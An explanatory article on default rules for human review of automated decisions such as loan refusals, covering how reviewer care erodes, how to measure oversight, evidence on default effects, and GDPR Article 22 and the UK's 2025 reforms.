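# Default rules for human review of automated decisions, and how they affect the erosion of oversight

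## What does it mean for human review to be the default?

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines a particular decision or recommendation made by software and has the power to change it. Banks, benefit offices, employers, hospitals and online platforms use software to sort or decide many cases, and in each field some rule determines which cases a person reviews. The rule may be in a statute, a contract, a firm's procedures or a product's settings. It usually includes a default, which is the outcome that follows when nobody chooses another. When review is the default, a person examines the case unless someone removes the review, whereas under a default of automation the software's result stands unless someone asks for a person to review it.

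### One refused loan under four rules

A woman applies to a bank for an £8,000 loan. The bank's software scores her application below the cut-off and produces a refusal. The rule the bank works under determines what happens next.

| Rule | Who must act for a person to look | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory review | The loan officer, and no party may waive the review | The bank has not refused her; the application stays open |
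| Review by default | The loan officer, unless someone entitled to do so removes the review | The review stays in place and the file goes to the officer |
| Review on request | The applicant, by asking | The refusal stands |
| No review | Nobody can bring a person in | The refusal stands |

Mandatory review is not strictly a default, because nobody can depart from it. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) compares examples of mandatory review and review on request from a 2020 European Commission White Paper. In the first, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. In the second, software may reject a credit card application as long as human review is possible afterwards. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example similar to the second in *What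 does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance from March 2026. A bank's software decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a human reviews the case only if the customer challenges the outcome.

Under review by default, either the applicant or the officer might not act. If the applicant does nothing, her file goes to an officer. If the officer also does nothing, perhaps because of a backlog, the outcome depends on the bank's rule. One bank might hold the refusal until an officer signs it, while another might send it after 48 hours unless an officer stops it. Both could truthfully advertise review by default, but when officers fall behind, applicants at the first bank wait, while those at the second get refusals that nobody has read.

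### Why "opt-in" and "opt-out" confuse

"Opt-in" and "opt-out" are ambiguous because they can refer to either the automation or the human review. An applicant who ticks a box marked "instant decision" opts in to automation and out of human review, so either label is correct. Similarly, a "right to opt out of automated decisions" may give people a human reviewer only if they ask, which makes the review opt-in. "Review by default" and "review on request" are clearer because both refer to the review.

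In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) consider the phrase "human in the loop" too vague to mean anything in practice. They cite a typical definition, that it means keeping human input in the decision process "at some level". They would rather ask, among other things, whether a system acts unless a person stops it or only when a person tells it to. They treat this default as one of many design choices, along with what the person can see and when she can step in, so knowing the default isn't enough to tell whether the review is any good.

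### Who can bring a person in, or keep one out

In the loan example, the applicant often isn't the one who chooses whether a person reviews the decision. EU data protection law gives her a right to obtain human intervention when a bank relies on her consent or on contractual necessity for a solely automated decision, but the bank decides whether to include a loan officer in the process in the first place. The company that makes the scoring software may have decided even earlier, by shipping it with automatic refusals turned on. Another of the White Paper's examples is a driverless car that must stop operating when visibility drops too low for its sensors. Its designers set that threshold long before anyone rode in the car.

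Reviewers can also change the default in practice. Employers told the ICO that their hiring managers had to review candidates' scores and select people by hand. But the evidence behind the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* frequently suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or responses of low-scoring candidates. For those candidates, the managers had in effect made no review the default, even though the procedure required a person to review everyone.

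Regulators decide what counts as human review. A decision is solely automated if a machine makes it without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when someone considers the result and has the authority, information, competence and time to change it. Under the ICO's draft guidance, that person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, and ad hoc spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. A bank that reviews only one in fifty refusals is therefore still making solely automated decisions in the other forty-nine.

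### Altering rules, presumptions and the burden of proof

How easy it is to leave a default depends on its altering rule, which determines who may leave, by what steps, and with how much effort or expense. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, defines altering rules for contract law as the necessary and sufficient conditions for displacing a default. One bank might let a loan applicant give up review by leaving a pre-ticked box alone, while another might require her to sign a separate statement after reading what she is giving up. Both banks have review by default, but they would probably review different shares of files. Ayres wants lawmakers to weigh the burden of altering a default, the harm from mistakes, and the harm that altering may do to other people. The harm to other people is easy to miss with automated decisions. An applicant who waives review gets her answer sooner, but an officer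 who never sees her file cannot notice a fault in the software that affects everyone else with a similar job or address.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, proposes a "presumption of automation by default" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It applies to systems that only make recommendations, when staff rely heavily on those recommendations. Under this presumption, the organisation should treat the system as if it were running on its own, and oversee it accordingly, unless there is evidence to the contrary. A bank whose officers nearly always follow the score could not assume by default that its officers make the decisions.

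The party that bears the burden of proof on a disputed point must produce evidence, and loses the point if the evidence falls short. Suppose the applicant complains that nobody read her file, and no record exists either way. She wins the point if the burden is on the bank and loses it if the burden is on her. With the burden on her, she was always likely to lose, because any logs would be the bank's. Article 5(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) leans towards putting the burden on the bank, since it requires the organisation in charge of the data to "be able to demonstrate" that it complies with the regulation's principles.

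### A necessary link, or someone who can step in

The word "default" does not capture the difference between the two banks with slow loan officers, but a distinction from Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, does. They call a person's involvement constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, and corrective if the process produces a decision by default but she can prevent, modify or override it. They compare a person in the constitutive role to a gate and one in the corrective role to a switch.

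A gate and a switch can be adjacent levels on a familiar scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. On the scale, this is one more increase in machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a difference in kind, because their test is what happens when the human does nothing. By that test, a bank that waits for a signature before acting has a gate, while a bank that acts after 48 hours unless an officer objects has a switch, even if its officers look at every file and let most of them through.

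Mandatory review in the loan example is constitutive, then, and review by default can be constitutive or corrective. Review on request is harder to place. It is plainly corrective, but Baum and Laux classify corrective involvement partly by whether the person can act before the output takes effect, and their category for later involvement covers periodic review aimed at the system's future behaviour. An officer who reverses a single refusal one week after it was sent fits neither description well. Their remark that everything depends on where one draws the boundary of the process resolves this. The officer's role is corrective if the process is the original refusal, but constitutive if it is the appeal, which cannot end without her. Lazcoz and de Hert call the same officer a human "out of the loop", which is another reason to describe who must act instead of using the language of loops.

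A person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is necessary to the process but is not a good check on it. Her role is constitutive, and Baum and Laux would not call her an overseer. They reserve that word for someone whom the organisation has prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Oversight in their sense is always corrective. This is partly a matter of definition, since a loan officer who has to sign each refusal and reads each file carefully is overseeing the software in the ordinary sense. Baum and Laux can accommodate her by giving her both roles, but they warn that the roles conflict, because someone who helps to run a process has less distance from it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote, assesses the effectiveness of oversight by whether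 it makes harm less likely and less severe.

### How to tell whether review is eroding

Oversight erodes when, over time, people review a smaller share of cases, review them less carefully or catch fewer errors, even if the formal rule stays the same. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this decline can be under way long before any particular failure slips through. Someone has to measure it, and each available measure can be misleading.

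The simplest measure is the share of cases reviewed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), for example, puts the share of AI agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review below 0.01%. Erosion is a fall between two dates, so a low share at one date doesn't show it. When review happens on request, the share depends on the request rate, the proportion of affected people who ask. That rate may be low because there are few mistakes or, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, because people don't know the procedure or fear that using it will count against them. The overturn rate, the proportion of requested reviews that change the decision, covers only the people who asked.

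Time per case is an indirect measure of care. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) starts from the fact that the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes cannot exceed the reviewer time available. Suppose a bank issues 100 refusals a day, and its officers have 20 hours to review them, just enough to spend 12 minutes on each. Ten of the refusals are wrong, and the officers catch 6. If the volume doubles and the staff stays the same, each file gets 6 minutes. Suppose the officers then catch only 30% of the errors instead of 60%. They still catch 6 a day, so the bank's count of corrected mistakes doesn't change, but they now miss 14 instead of 4. These figures are invented, but there is some evidence from patent offices that reducing review time has such effects. The studies that *Flow-by-Flow* draws on found that when a promotion cut the hours examiners had for each application, they searched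 less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Still, a short review is not necessarily careless, because some files are easy.

The override rate, the share of machine recommendations that a reviewer rejects, is the easiest figure for organisations to produce, but it proves almost nothing on its own. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged the cases. Three imaginary groups of reviewers, each with 10,000 cases, show how little we can conclude from the 95% figure.

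| | Machine errors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewers, good machine | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Weak reviewers, poor machine | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 0 | 5% |
| Reviewers who override at random, good machine | 500 | 25 | 475 | 475 | 5% |

A low override rate may mean that the machine is right, or it may come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. Both can be true at once, because long oversight of a system that is usually right induces this bias, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues in its discussion of AI systems that write and test software. A high rate doesn't prove that review is working either, since the third group could double its overrides and still be guessing. Comparing the override rate with the machine's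 error rate, if it has been measured, would distinguish the first group from the second but not from the third. Someone has to read the cases to identify the third group, which is easier if reviewers have written down their reasons, as the audit toolkit in the ICO's *Human review* recommends.

The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, comes closest to what anyone wants to know. It needs a companion, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise. Write H for the detection rate and F for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard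 formulas for checking AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the mean on the normal curve, d′ measures the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and c measures how much evidence she wants before she acts.

Suppose a loan officer catches 84% of the software's wrong refusals and wrongly changes 16% of its correct ones. Her d′ is 2 and her c is 0. Then the bank introduces a productivity target that rewards quick acceptance, a kind of incentive that Gaube and colleagues list among the threats to oversight. She now catches 50% of wrong refusals and wrongly changes about 2% of correct ones. Her d′ is still 2, so she can tell the two apart as well as before, but her c has risen to 1 because she is more reluctant to overturn a refusal. If the software errs in one case out of twenty, the share of files that end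 up right rises from 84% to 95%, but half of the wrongly refused applicants now stay refused, up from 16%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy and agreement figures can hide such a shift. Whether the shift is a mistake depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and the bank and the applicant may well weigh a wrong refusal differently.

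Measuring detection requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A bank seldom knows this, since it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The usual remedy is to plant errors, as airport security does by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent, and some tasks contained a hidden defect. The experiment measured three separate dimensions of oversight: how thorough participants thought they had been, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed the defect. Planted errors only test for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. When there are few of them, a single miss also changes the detection rate a lot. A reviewer who misses one of four planted errors has a rate of 75%, and one who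 misses two has a rate of 50%.

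## Why would a default change how much review takes place?

People usually end up with an option more often when it is the default than when they have to choose it. If choosing took no effort and everyone knew what they wanted, a default would not change how many loan refusals an officer reads, because applicants who wanted a review would ask for one and the rest would waive it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses three explanations for the effect of defaults, which it calls ease, endorsement and endowment.

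Ease refers to the effort of departing from the default. If review happens only on request, an applicant who wants a person to look at her refusal has to find the form, explain herself and wait, and some applicants won't bother. Endorsement means that people read a default as advice. If the bank's letter mentions review only as something she may request, she may conclude that few people need it. Endorsement has less effect on people who distrust whoever set the default. Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have, and losing something tends to hurt more than failing to gain it. An applicant who gets a review by default would have to give it up to opt out.

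The loan officer also faces a default when she reviews a file. The software's refusal is on her screen before she starts, and it stands unless she changes it. Agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing may require a written explanation. The score looks like the bank's advice, and the refusal is the status quo. The same effects that keep a file in her queue may therefore keep her from changing the result once she opens it.

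### How large are default effects?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. Where the outcome was a yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Forty-six comparisons found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect, and two found that people chose an option less often when it was the default. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices.

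Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each of the three explanations. Designs that scored higher on endorsement and endowment had larger effects, while ease made no detectable difference. However, few of the studies varied the effort of leaving the default by much, as real rules do. Chile, for example, used to let people leave the organ donor register by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. The null result is therefore no reason to think that a ten-page appeal form wouldn't deter appeals.

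Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Researchers disagree about whether nudges work at all. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (later papers quote 0.43), with 0.62 for defaults. They saw signs of moderate publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are published more often than failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) judged the bias severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. When they reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of the bias, the overall effect fell to 0.04.

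The result for defaults is less damning than that title suggests. Maier and colleagues did not estimate defaults separately, but grouped them with other "structure" nudges, such as changes to the range of options. The corrected estimate for this group was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and they call the evidence undecided. They found strong evidence that nudges that only supply information have an average effect of zero. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 from three other corrections, yet they name defaults as an exception to their title, citing the 2019 meta-analysis. In that meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues ran tests for publication bias, which suggested that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. They advise caution because such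 tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

An average near zero is also consistent with effects well above zero in some studies. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) refits two of the correction models and finds that true effects vary widely between studies in both. Those in the expected direction average 0.26 in one model and 0.44 in the other. The overall average is near zero because the models assume that true effects are spread symmetrically, which implies that strong positive effects have unpublished negative counterparts. But the published results could look much the same if most nudges do little and a few do a lot. The bloggers at Data Colada go further and object to averaging such different studies at all.

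The newest synthesis, reported in *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), does not settle the matter. It combined fourteen earlier meta-analyses and found an average effect of 0.27, which fell to about zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Structure nudges again had the largest estimate, 0.40, but their difference from other nudges was not statistically reliable. The article also cites trials by two government nudge units, where effects averaged 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. The government trials did not include true changes of default, so their results apply more to reminders and redesigned letters than to review.

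Defaults probably move people more than most nudges, but 27 points is not a reliable prediction for any particular bank. These meta-analyses also cover choices about things like savings, food and organ donation, so applying them to requests for a human reviewer is an extrapolation.

### Penalty defaults and slippery defaults

Ayres and Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that instead of choosing the default most people would want, lawmakers should sometimes choose one that one side dislikes, so that this side has to speak up to escape it. They called this a penalty default. Their best-known example comes from *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case about a mill that stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft. Under the rule in that case, a carrier does not pay for unusual losses it could not have foreseen, so a miller with a lot at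 stake has a reason to say so in advance.

A penalty default can succeed even if almost everyone opts out of it. Suppose the law suspended every automated refusal by a bank until an officer had signed it, but exempted banks that published their software's error rate. Banks with good software would publish the rate. Officers might then review few refusals, but the rule would still have succeeded because the regulator would know the error rates.

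Lawmakers who want people to stay in the default need the opposite kind of rule, which Ayres calls an "impeding" altering rule. It makes leaving the default hard enough that only some people do. The result is a sticky default, which falls between an ordinary default and a mandatory rule. Ayres recommends it when a waiver may harm the person who signs it or somebody else, but not badly enough to justify a ban. Other altering rules guard against mistakes, for instance by making a waiver valid only if the contract gives reasons for it.

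*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) examines a default that US regulators meant to be hard to leave, but that banks made easy to leave. Banks used to let debit card and cash machine transactions overdraw an account and then charge a fee, on average $27. A federal regulator found that, at the banks it studied, 14% of customers incurred more than 90% of all overdraft fees in 2006. Under rules that took effect in 2010, a bank could charge for these overdrafts only if the customer had agreed to it. The rules for leaving the default looked strict, because customers had to actively agree after receiving a separate notice, and banks had to give the same account terms to those who didn't agree.

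| Customers | Share who had agreed to the fees |
|---|---|
| All accounts at a sample of large banks, end of 2010 | 15% |
| Those with 4 to 10 overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 35% |
| Those with more than 10 overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 45% |
| The same heavy users, at the banks where most customers agreed | 66% |
| New accounts at some of the large banks, by 2012 | over 50% |
| All accounts at community banks that offered the coverage | 60% |

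The first row shows that 85% of accounts stayed with the default. But about three quarters of customers never overdrew, so the setting made little difference to them. Many of the frequent overdrafters, the people regulators most wanted to protect, left the default. Banks' total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, by one estimate.

The banks got this result by working on the same mechanisms that usually keep people in a default. They posted staff beside cash machines and telephoned frequent overdrafters, so that agreeing took almost no effort. New customers had to tick a box either way, so staying in the default took as much effort as leaving it. Banks also approached existing customers before the rule took effect, when agreeing meant keeping the account as it was. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing. In a 2012 survey,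 more than three quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay $35. Over half of those who had paid a fee on a card or cash machine transaction did not believe they had ever agreed to the coverage, though some customers may really have wanted it.

Willis compares this with automatic enrolment in workplace pensions, where one study found participation above 85% among new staff, nearly double the earlier rate. The employer, the pension provider and most employees all gain when people stay enrolled. She expects people to opt out of a default when a motivated firm opposes it and can reach them, the decision is confusing, and they are unsure what they want.

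A right to human review could easily meet all four conditions. A bank that wanted to save officers' time could offer applicants an "instant decision" and describe the review as a delay. The bank may not even need to persuade applicants to give up the review, because it also employs the officer who does it. It can raise her daily target so that she stops reading closely, even though the review formally remains in place.

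### When does a careful check pay?

Review by default is fully a default only for the applicant, whose file goes to an officer if she does nothing. The officer still has to read the file, just as someone with a booked flu jab still has to turn up. *Emotion Beyond Bias* distinguishes lasting choices, such as joining a pension scheme, from behaviour that a person must repeat each time. It predicts that nudges suit lasting choices better, though nobody has yet tested this. Officers have to read each new file carefully, so whether they do may depend more on their incentives than on the default.

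A simple model describes those incentives. A careful check pays for the reviewer when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, d is the chance that a careful check finds the error, L is the loss the reviewer bears if she misses it, and c is what the check costs her in time and effort. Take d = 0.8, L = 100 and c = 2, with L and c in the same units. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a check gains her 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 on average, which is more than it costs. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, the gain is only 1.6 and she does better to click "approve". Doubling L to 200 brings the gain up to 3.2, and checking pays again. With the original L, the tipping point is an error rate of c/(d × L), or 2.5%.

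L is the reviewer's loss, not the applicant's. An applicant might lose her home through a wrong refusal while the officer loses nothing, because nobody ever finds out. Liability rules and audits can narrow that gap. Similarly, p is the error rate the officer believes the software has. She may underestimate it because she doesn't see the errors she misses, and once she stops checking she has little chance to discover her mistake. The value of p also varies between files. A sensible officer would read the odd-looking ones and accept the software's decision on the rest, so in practice careful checking would decline gradually instead of stopping all at once at 2.5%.

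A longer queue raises c, since every minute spent on one file is taken from another. Time pressure may also make the software's answer more attractive in itself. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found, in four experiments and four pilots, that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. The participants weren't reviewing software's answers, but an officer with six minutes per file is in a similar position to the hurried group.

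### Why a better machine can leave more errors

In this model, better software can lead to more wrong results. When the software errs in 5% of cases and the officer checks every file, she catches four errors in five, so 1% of applicants get a wrong result. If the bank then buys software that errs in 2% of cases, she stops checking and 2% of applicants get a wrong result, twice as many as before. Unless something else changes, the software's error rate has to fall below 1% before applicants are better off than they were with the old software and an attentive officer.

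*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who gives the final say either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices follow the employer's aims more closely, but the person can learn useful things about the case if she has a reason to make the effort. The more reliable the AI, the less likely her effort is to affect the outcome. An employer who wants that effort is therefore more likely to give the person the final say, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

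In the reviewer model, a less reliable AI keeps p high enough to make checking worthwhile for the officer. From the applicant's point of view, this is a strange remedy, because it adds errors to encourage officers to look for them. Raising L or lowering c would also encourage checking, without making the software worse.

Dell'Acqua tested the effect on people in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. They also judged the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI. The model allows for this lower accuracy but does not require it, since a better AI could have made up for the lost effort. The recruiters were working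 on a one-off task and would never have to work with a bad hire, so their L was probably lower than in their ordinary jobs. Forty-four CVs are also too few to show how a year of using a good system affects attention.

### How far can care fall before review on request does better?

If reviewers' care can fall this easily, review by default might correct fewer errors than review on request. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly. All the figures here are illustrative. Under review on request, 10% of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a person to review the decision, and 80% of those succeed. Under review by default, every file goes to an officer. One who reads carefully finds only half the errors, perhaps because no applicant has written in to point out what is wrong, and one who reads carelessly finds none.

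| Rule | Share of errors corrected | Wrong refusals corrected, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 10% × 80% = 8% | 16 |
| Review by default, 90% of files read carefully | 90% × 50% = 45% | 90 |
| Review by default, 10% of files read carefully | 10% × 50% = 5% | 10 |

To find the break-even point, write r for the share of wrongly refused people who ask, v for the share of those who succeed, s for the share of files that officers read carefully under review by default, and d, as before, for the chance that a careful reading finds an error. The two rules correct equally many errors when s × d = r × v, so

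s = (r × v) / d = (0.10 × 0.80) / 0.50 = 0.16

Review by default corrects more errors than review on request as long as officers read more than 16% of files carefully. That threshold is low, but it rises with the request rate. If 30% of wrongly refused people asked for a review, officers would have to read 48% of files carefully to correct as many errors, and if only 2% asked, 3.2% would be enough. These figures assume that officers choose which files to read carefully at random. If they are good at spotting suspicious files, review by default can still correct more errors when they read a smaller share carefully.

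The two defaults can correct the same number of errors with very different amounts of work. At the break-even point, officers read 1,600 files carefully to correct 16 errors. Suppose that under review on request 2% of the correctly refused applicants also ask. Officers then have 216 files to read, 20 from people the software wrongly refused and 196 from people it correctly refused, and they correct the same 16 errors. Review on request also gives an officer more reason to check carefully, because about 9% of the refusals in her pile are wrong, compared with 2% of all refusals. With d = 0.8, L = 100 and c = 2, a careful check gains her about 7.4, well above the effort c.

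This advantage depends on wrongly refused people being more likely than others to ask for review, and in the example they are five times as likely. An applicant who doesn't know why the software refused her may have little idea whether it made a mistake. Under review on request, the 180 wrongly refused applicants who never ask stay refused, however carefully the officers read the other files.

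## What default does automated-decision law set?

Data protection law partly determines whether a bank may wait for refused applicants to ask for a review. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to take part in some decisions whether or not anyone asks, and in others only on request. Lawyers disagreed for years about which of these was the default. Britain kept a copy of the article when it left the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with rules that allow automated decisions by default. The EU is now negotiating its own changes.

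### Article 22 step by step

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to" a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by software without human intervention. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

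Article 22(2) then lifts the rule in three cases:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, or for entering into one.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

In contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision, but nobody intervenes unless she asks. A bank covered by an exception can therefore send refusals straight from the software and involve an officer only when an applicant asks. Without an exception, it must involve an officer in every refusal.

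The exceptions in Article 22 are its altering rules, and they give the choice to different parties. Only the applicant can give explicit consent, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Under the contract exception, the bank decides, without asking her, that it needs software to handle loan applications.

A lot therefore depends on what "necessary" means. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, interpreted it narrowly in its guidelines, under which automation isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method would do. Its example of a case that might pass was an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for a job and has no other practical way to sift them. By that test, a small lender with a dozen applications a day would struggle to justify leaving out its loan officer, but a large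 online lender might be able to. The exception is easiest to use where volumes are high, which is also where reviewers would have the least time for each file.

Article 22(3) does not cover decisions that a law authorises. Each such law has to supply its own safeguards. Under Recital 71, human intervention should be available "in any case", but recitals only help interpret the articles and create no duties by themselves. A benefits office working under one of these laws might offer only the ordinary appeal.

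Article 22(4) adds a limit for special category data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. Even when an exception applies, a fully automated decision may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits that use for reasons of substantial public interest.

### A prohibition, or a right that someone has to invoke?

"The right not to be subject to" an automated decision may forbid organisations to make such decisions, or it may let people object to them, in which case an organisation can automate until someone objects. The difference matters only when no exception applies.

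| Situation | If Article 22(1) is a prohibition | If it is a right to invoke |
|---|---|---|
| No exception applies, and the applicant does nothing | The bank has broken the law | The refusal stands |
| No exception applies, and the applicant objects | The bank has broken the law | A person must decide |
| An exception for contract or consent applies, and she does nothing | The refusal stands | The refusal stands |
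| An exception for contract or consent applies, and she asks for a person | A person must intervene | A person must intervene |

The case for reading Article 22 of the GDPR as a right people must invoke, rather than a ban, starts with the wording. The drafters used explicit language when they wanted a ban, as in Article 9, which states that processing special category data "shall be prohibited". A directive on police data, adopted by the EU on the same day, tells member states to prohibit solely automated decisions unless a law authorises them, so the drafters knew how to ban these decisions too. Article 22 is also in the chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object, which has no effect until someone uses it. Article 12, which sets deadlines for answering people's requests, covers Articles 15 to 22.

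The placement is the weakest of these points because the same chapter also contains duties that organisations must fulfil without being asked, such as telling people what data they collect.

The strongest textual argument for the other side is the consent exception. If a bank could automate decisions whenever applicants stayed silent, it would never need their explicit consent. Article 22(3) would also add little, since an applicant could already get a human decision by objecting under Article 22(1), at least where no exception applied. The structure makes more sense if people are protected by default and have to ask only when an exception has removed that protection. Recital 71 supports this reading because it lists the situations in which automated decisions "should be allowed", which suggests that they are not allowed elsewhere.

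The Working Party adopted the prohibition reading in its guidelines, partly because it protects people who never learn that software decided their case. The Court of Justice took the same view in SCHUFA, holding that nobody has to invoke the prohibition individually. This effectively ended the dispute in the EU. There are respectable arguments from the wording for the other reading, under which people must object, but that rule fits oddly with an exception for people who have consented.

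The prohibition is still narrower than mandatory review because its exceptions cover many banks. Applicants to those banks have to ask for human review if they want it.

### Britain starts from automation

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A keeps almost the same scope, covering decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and no meaningful human involvement. But an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make such decisions. For most kinds of data, it needs only an ordinary legal ground for using the data and the safeguards in Article 22C. Those safeguards require it to tell people about the decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

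| Situation | Old Article 22 | UK since 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, contract necessity or explicit consent | Software may decide, with a person on request | The same |
| Ordinary data, no exception applies | A person must take part | Software may usually decide, with a person on request |
| Special category data | A person must take part, with narrow exceptions | A person must take part, with narrow exceptions |

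The second row shows the change of default. Under the old rule, a letting agency that scored ten applicants for a flat could hardly have claimed that it needed software to choose between them, because an agent could read ten forms. The agency can now rely on its legitimate interests, provided these outweigh the applicants' own, and send the rejections automatically. An applicant who wants a person to review the decision must ask. A bank that already relied on the contract exception can carry on much as before.

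The rule for special category data remains close to the old one. A decision may be solely automated if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing it is based on. Otherwise, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22B separately bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. An organisation using this ground does not have to weigh its interests against the individual's, so without the bar it could drop both that test and the human decision-maker.

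The Act also requires some reviews without a request, in its part on police and other law enforcement bodies. These bodies normally owe people the same safeguards when a decision made by software harms them, but may withhold the safeguards for listed reasons, such as to avoid damaging an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This makes sense, since a suspect who doesn't know about a decision can't ask for a review. The same reasoning would apply to a job applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her, but in her case the Act relies on the employer's duty to inform her.

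For the intelligence services, the Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer could have stopped a decision, it falls outside the rule even if she never opened the file. Baum and Laux would call her role corrective.

Under Article 22D, ministers may make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that a described kind of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. If regulations declared that a loan officer's glance at a summary screen was meaningful, banks using such screens would no longer owe applicants the Article 22C safeguards, even though the article itself had not changed. Ministers can also add safeguards or rule out inadequate ones, so the power could also strengthen human review.

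### What the "decision support" label hides

The ICO, the British regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026, with a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The assessment describes the reform as a move away from a "prohibition-based model", which shows that the ICO had read the old article as a prohibition. The ICO expects the guidance to do more good than harm, mainly by reducing harm to individuals and giving firms more certainty, but it asks for more evidence on costs and benefits before the final version.

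In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported automated decision-making, though 10% of large ones did. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "AI-enabled analytics" or "decision support", because the law counts a decision as automated only if no human is meaningfully involved. It infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems "retain a level of human involvement".

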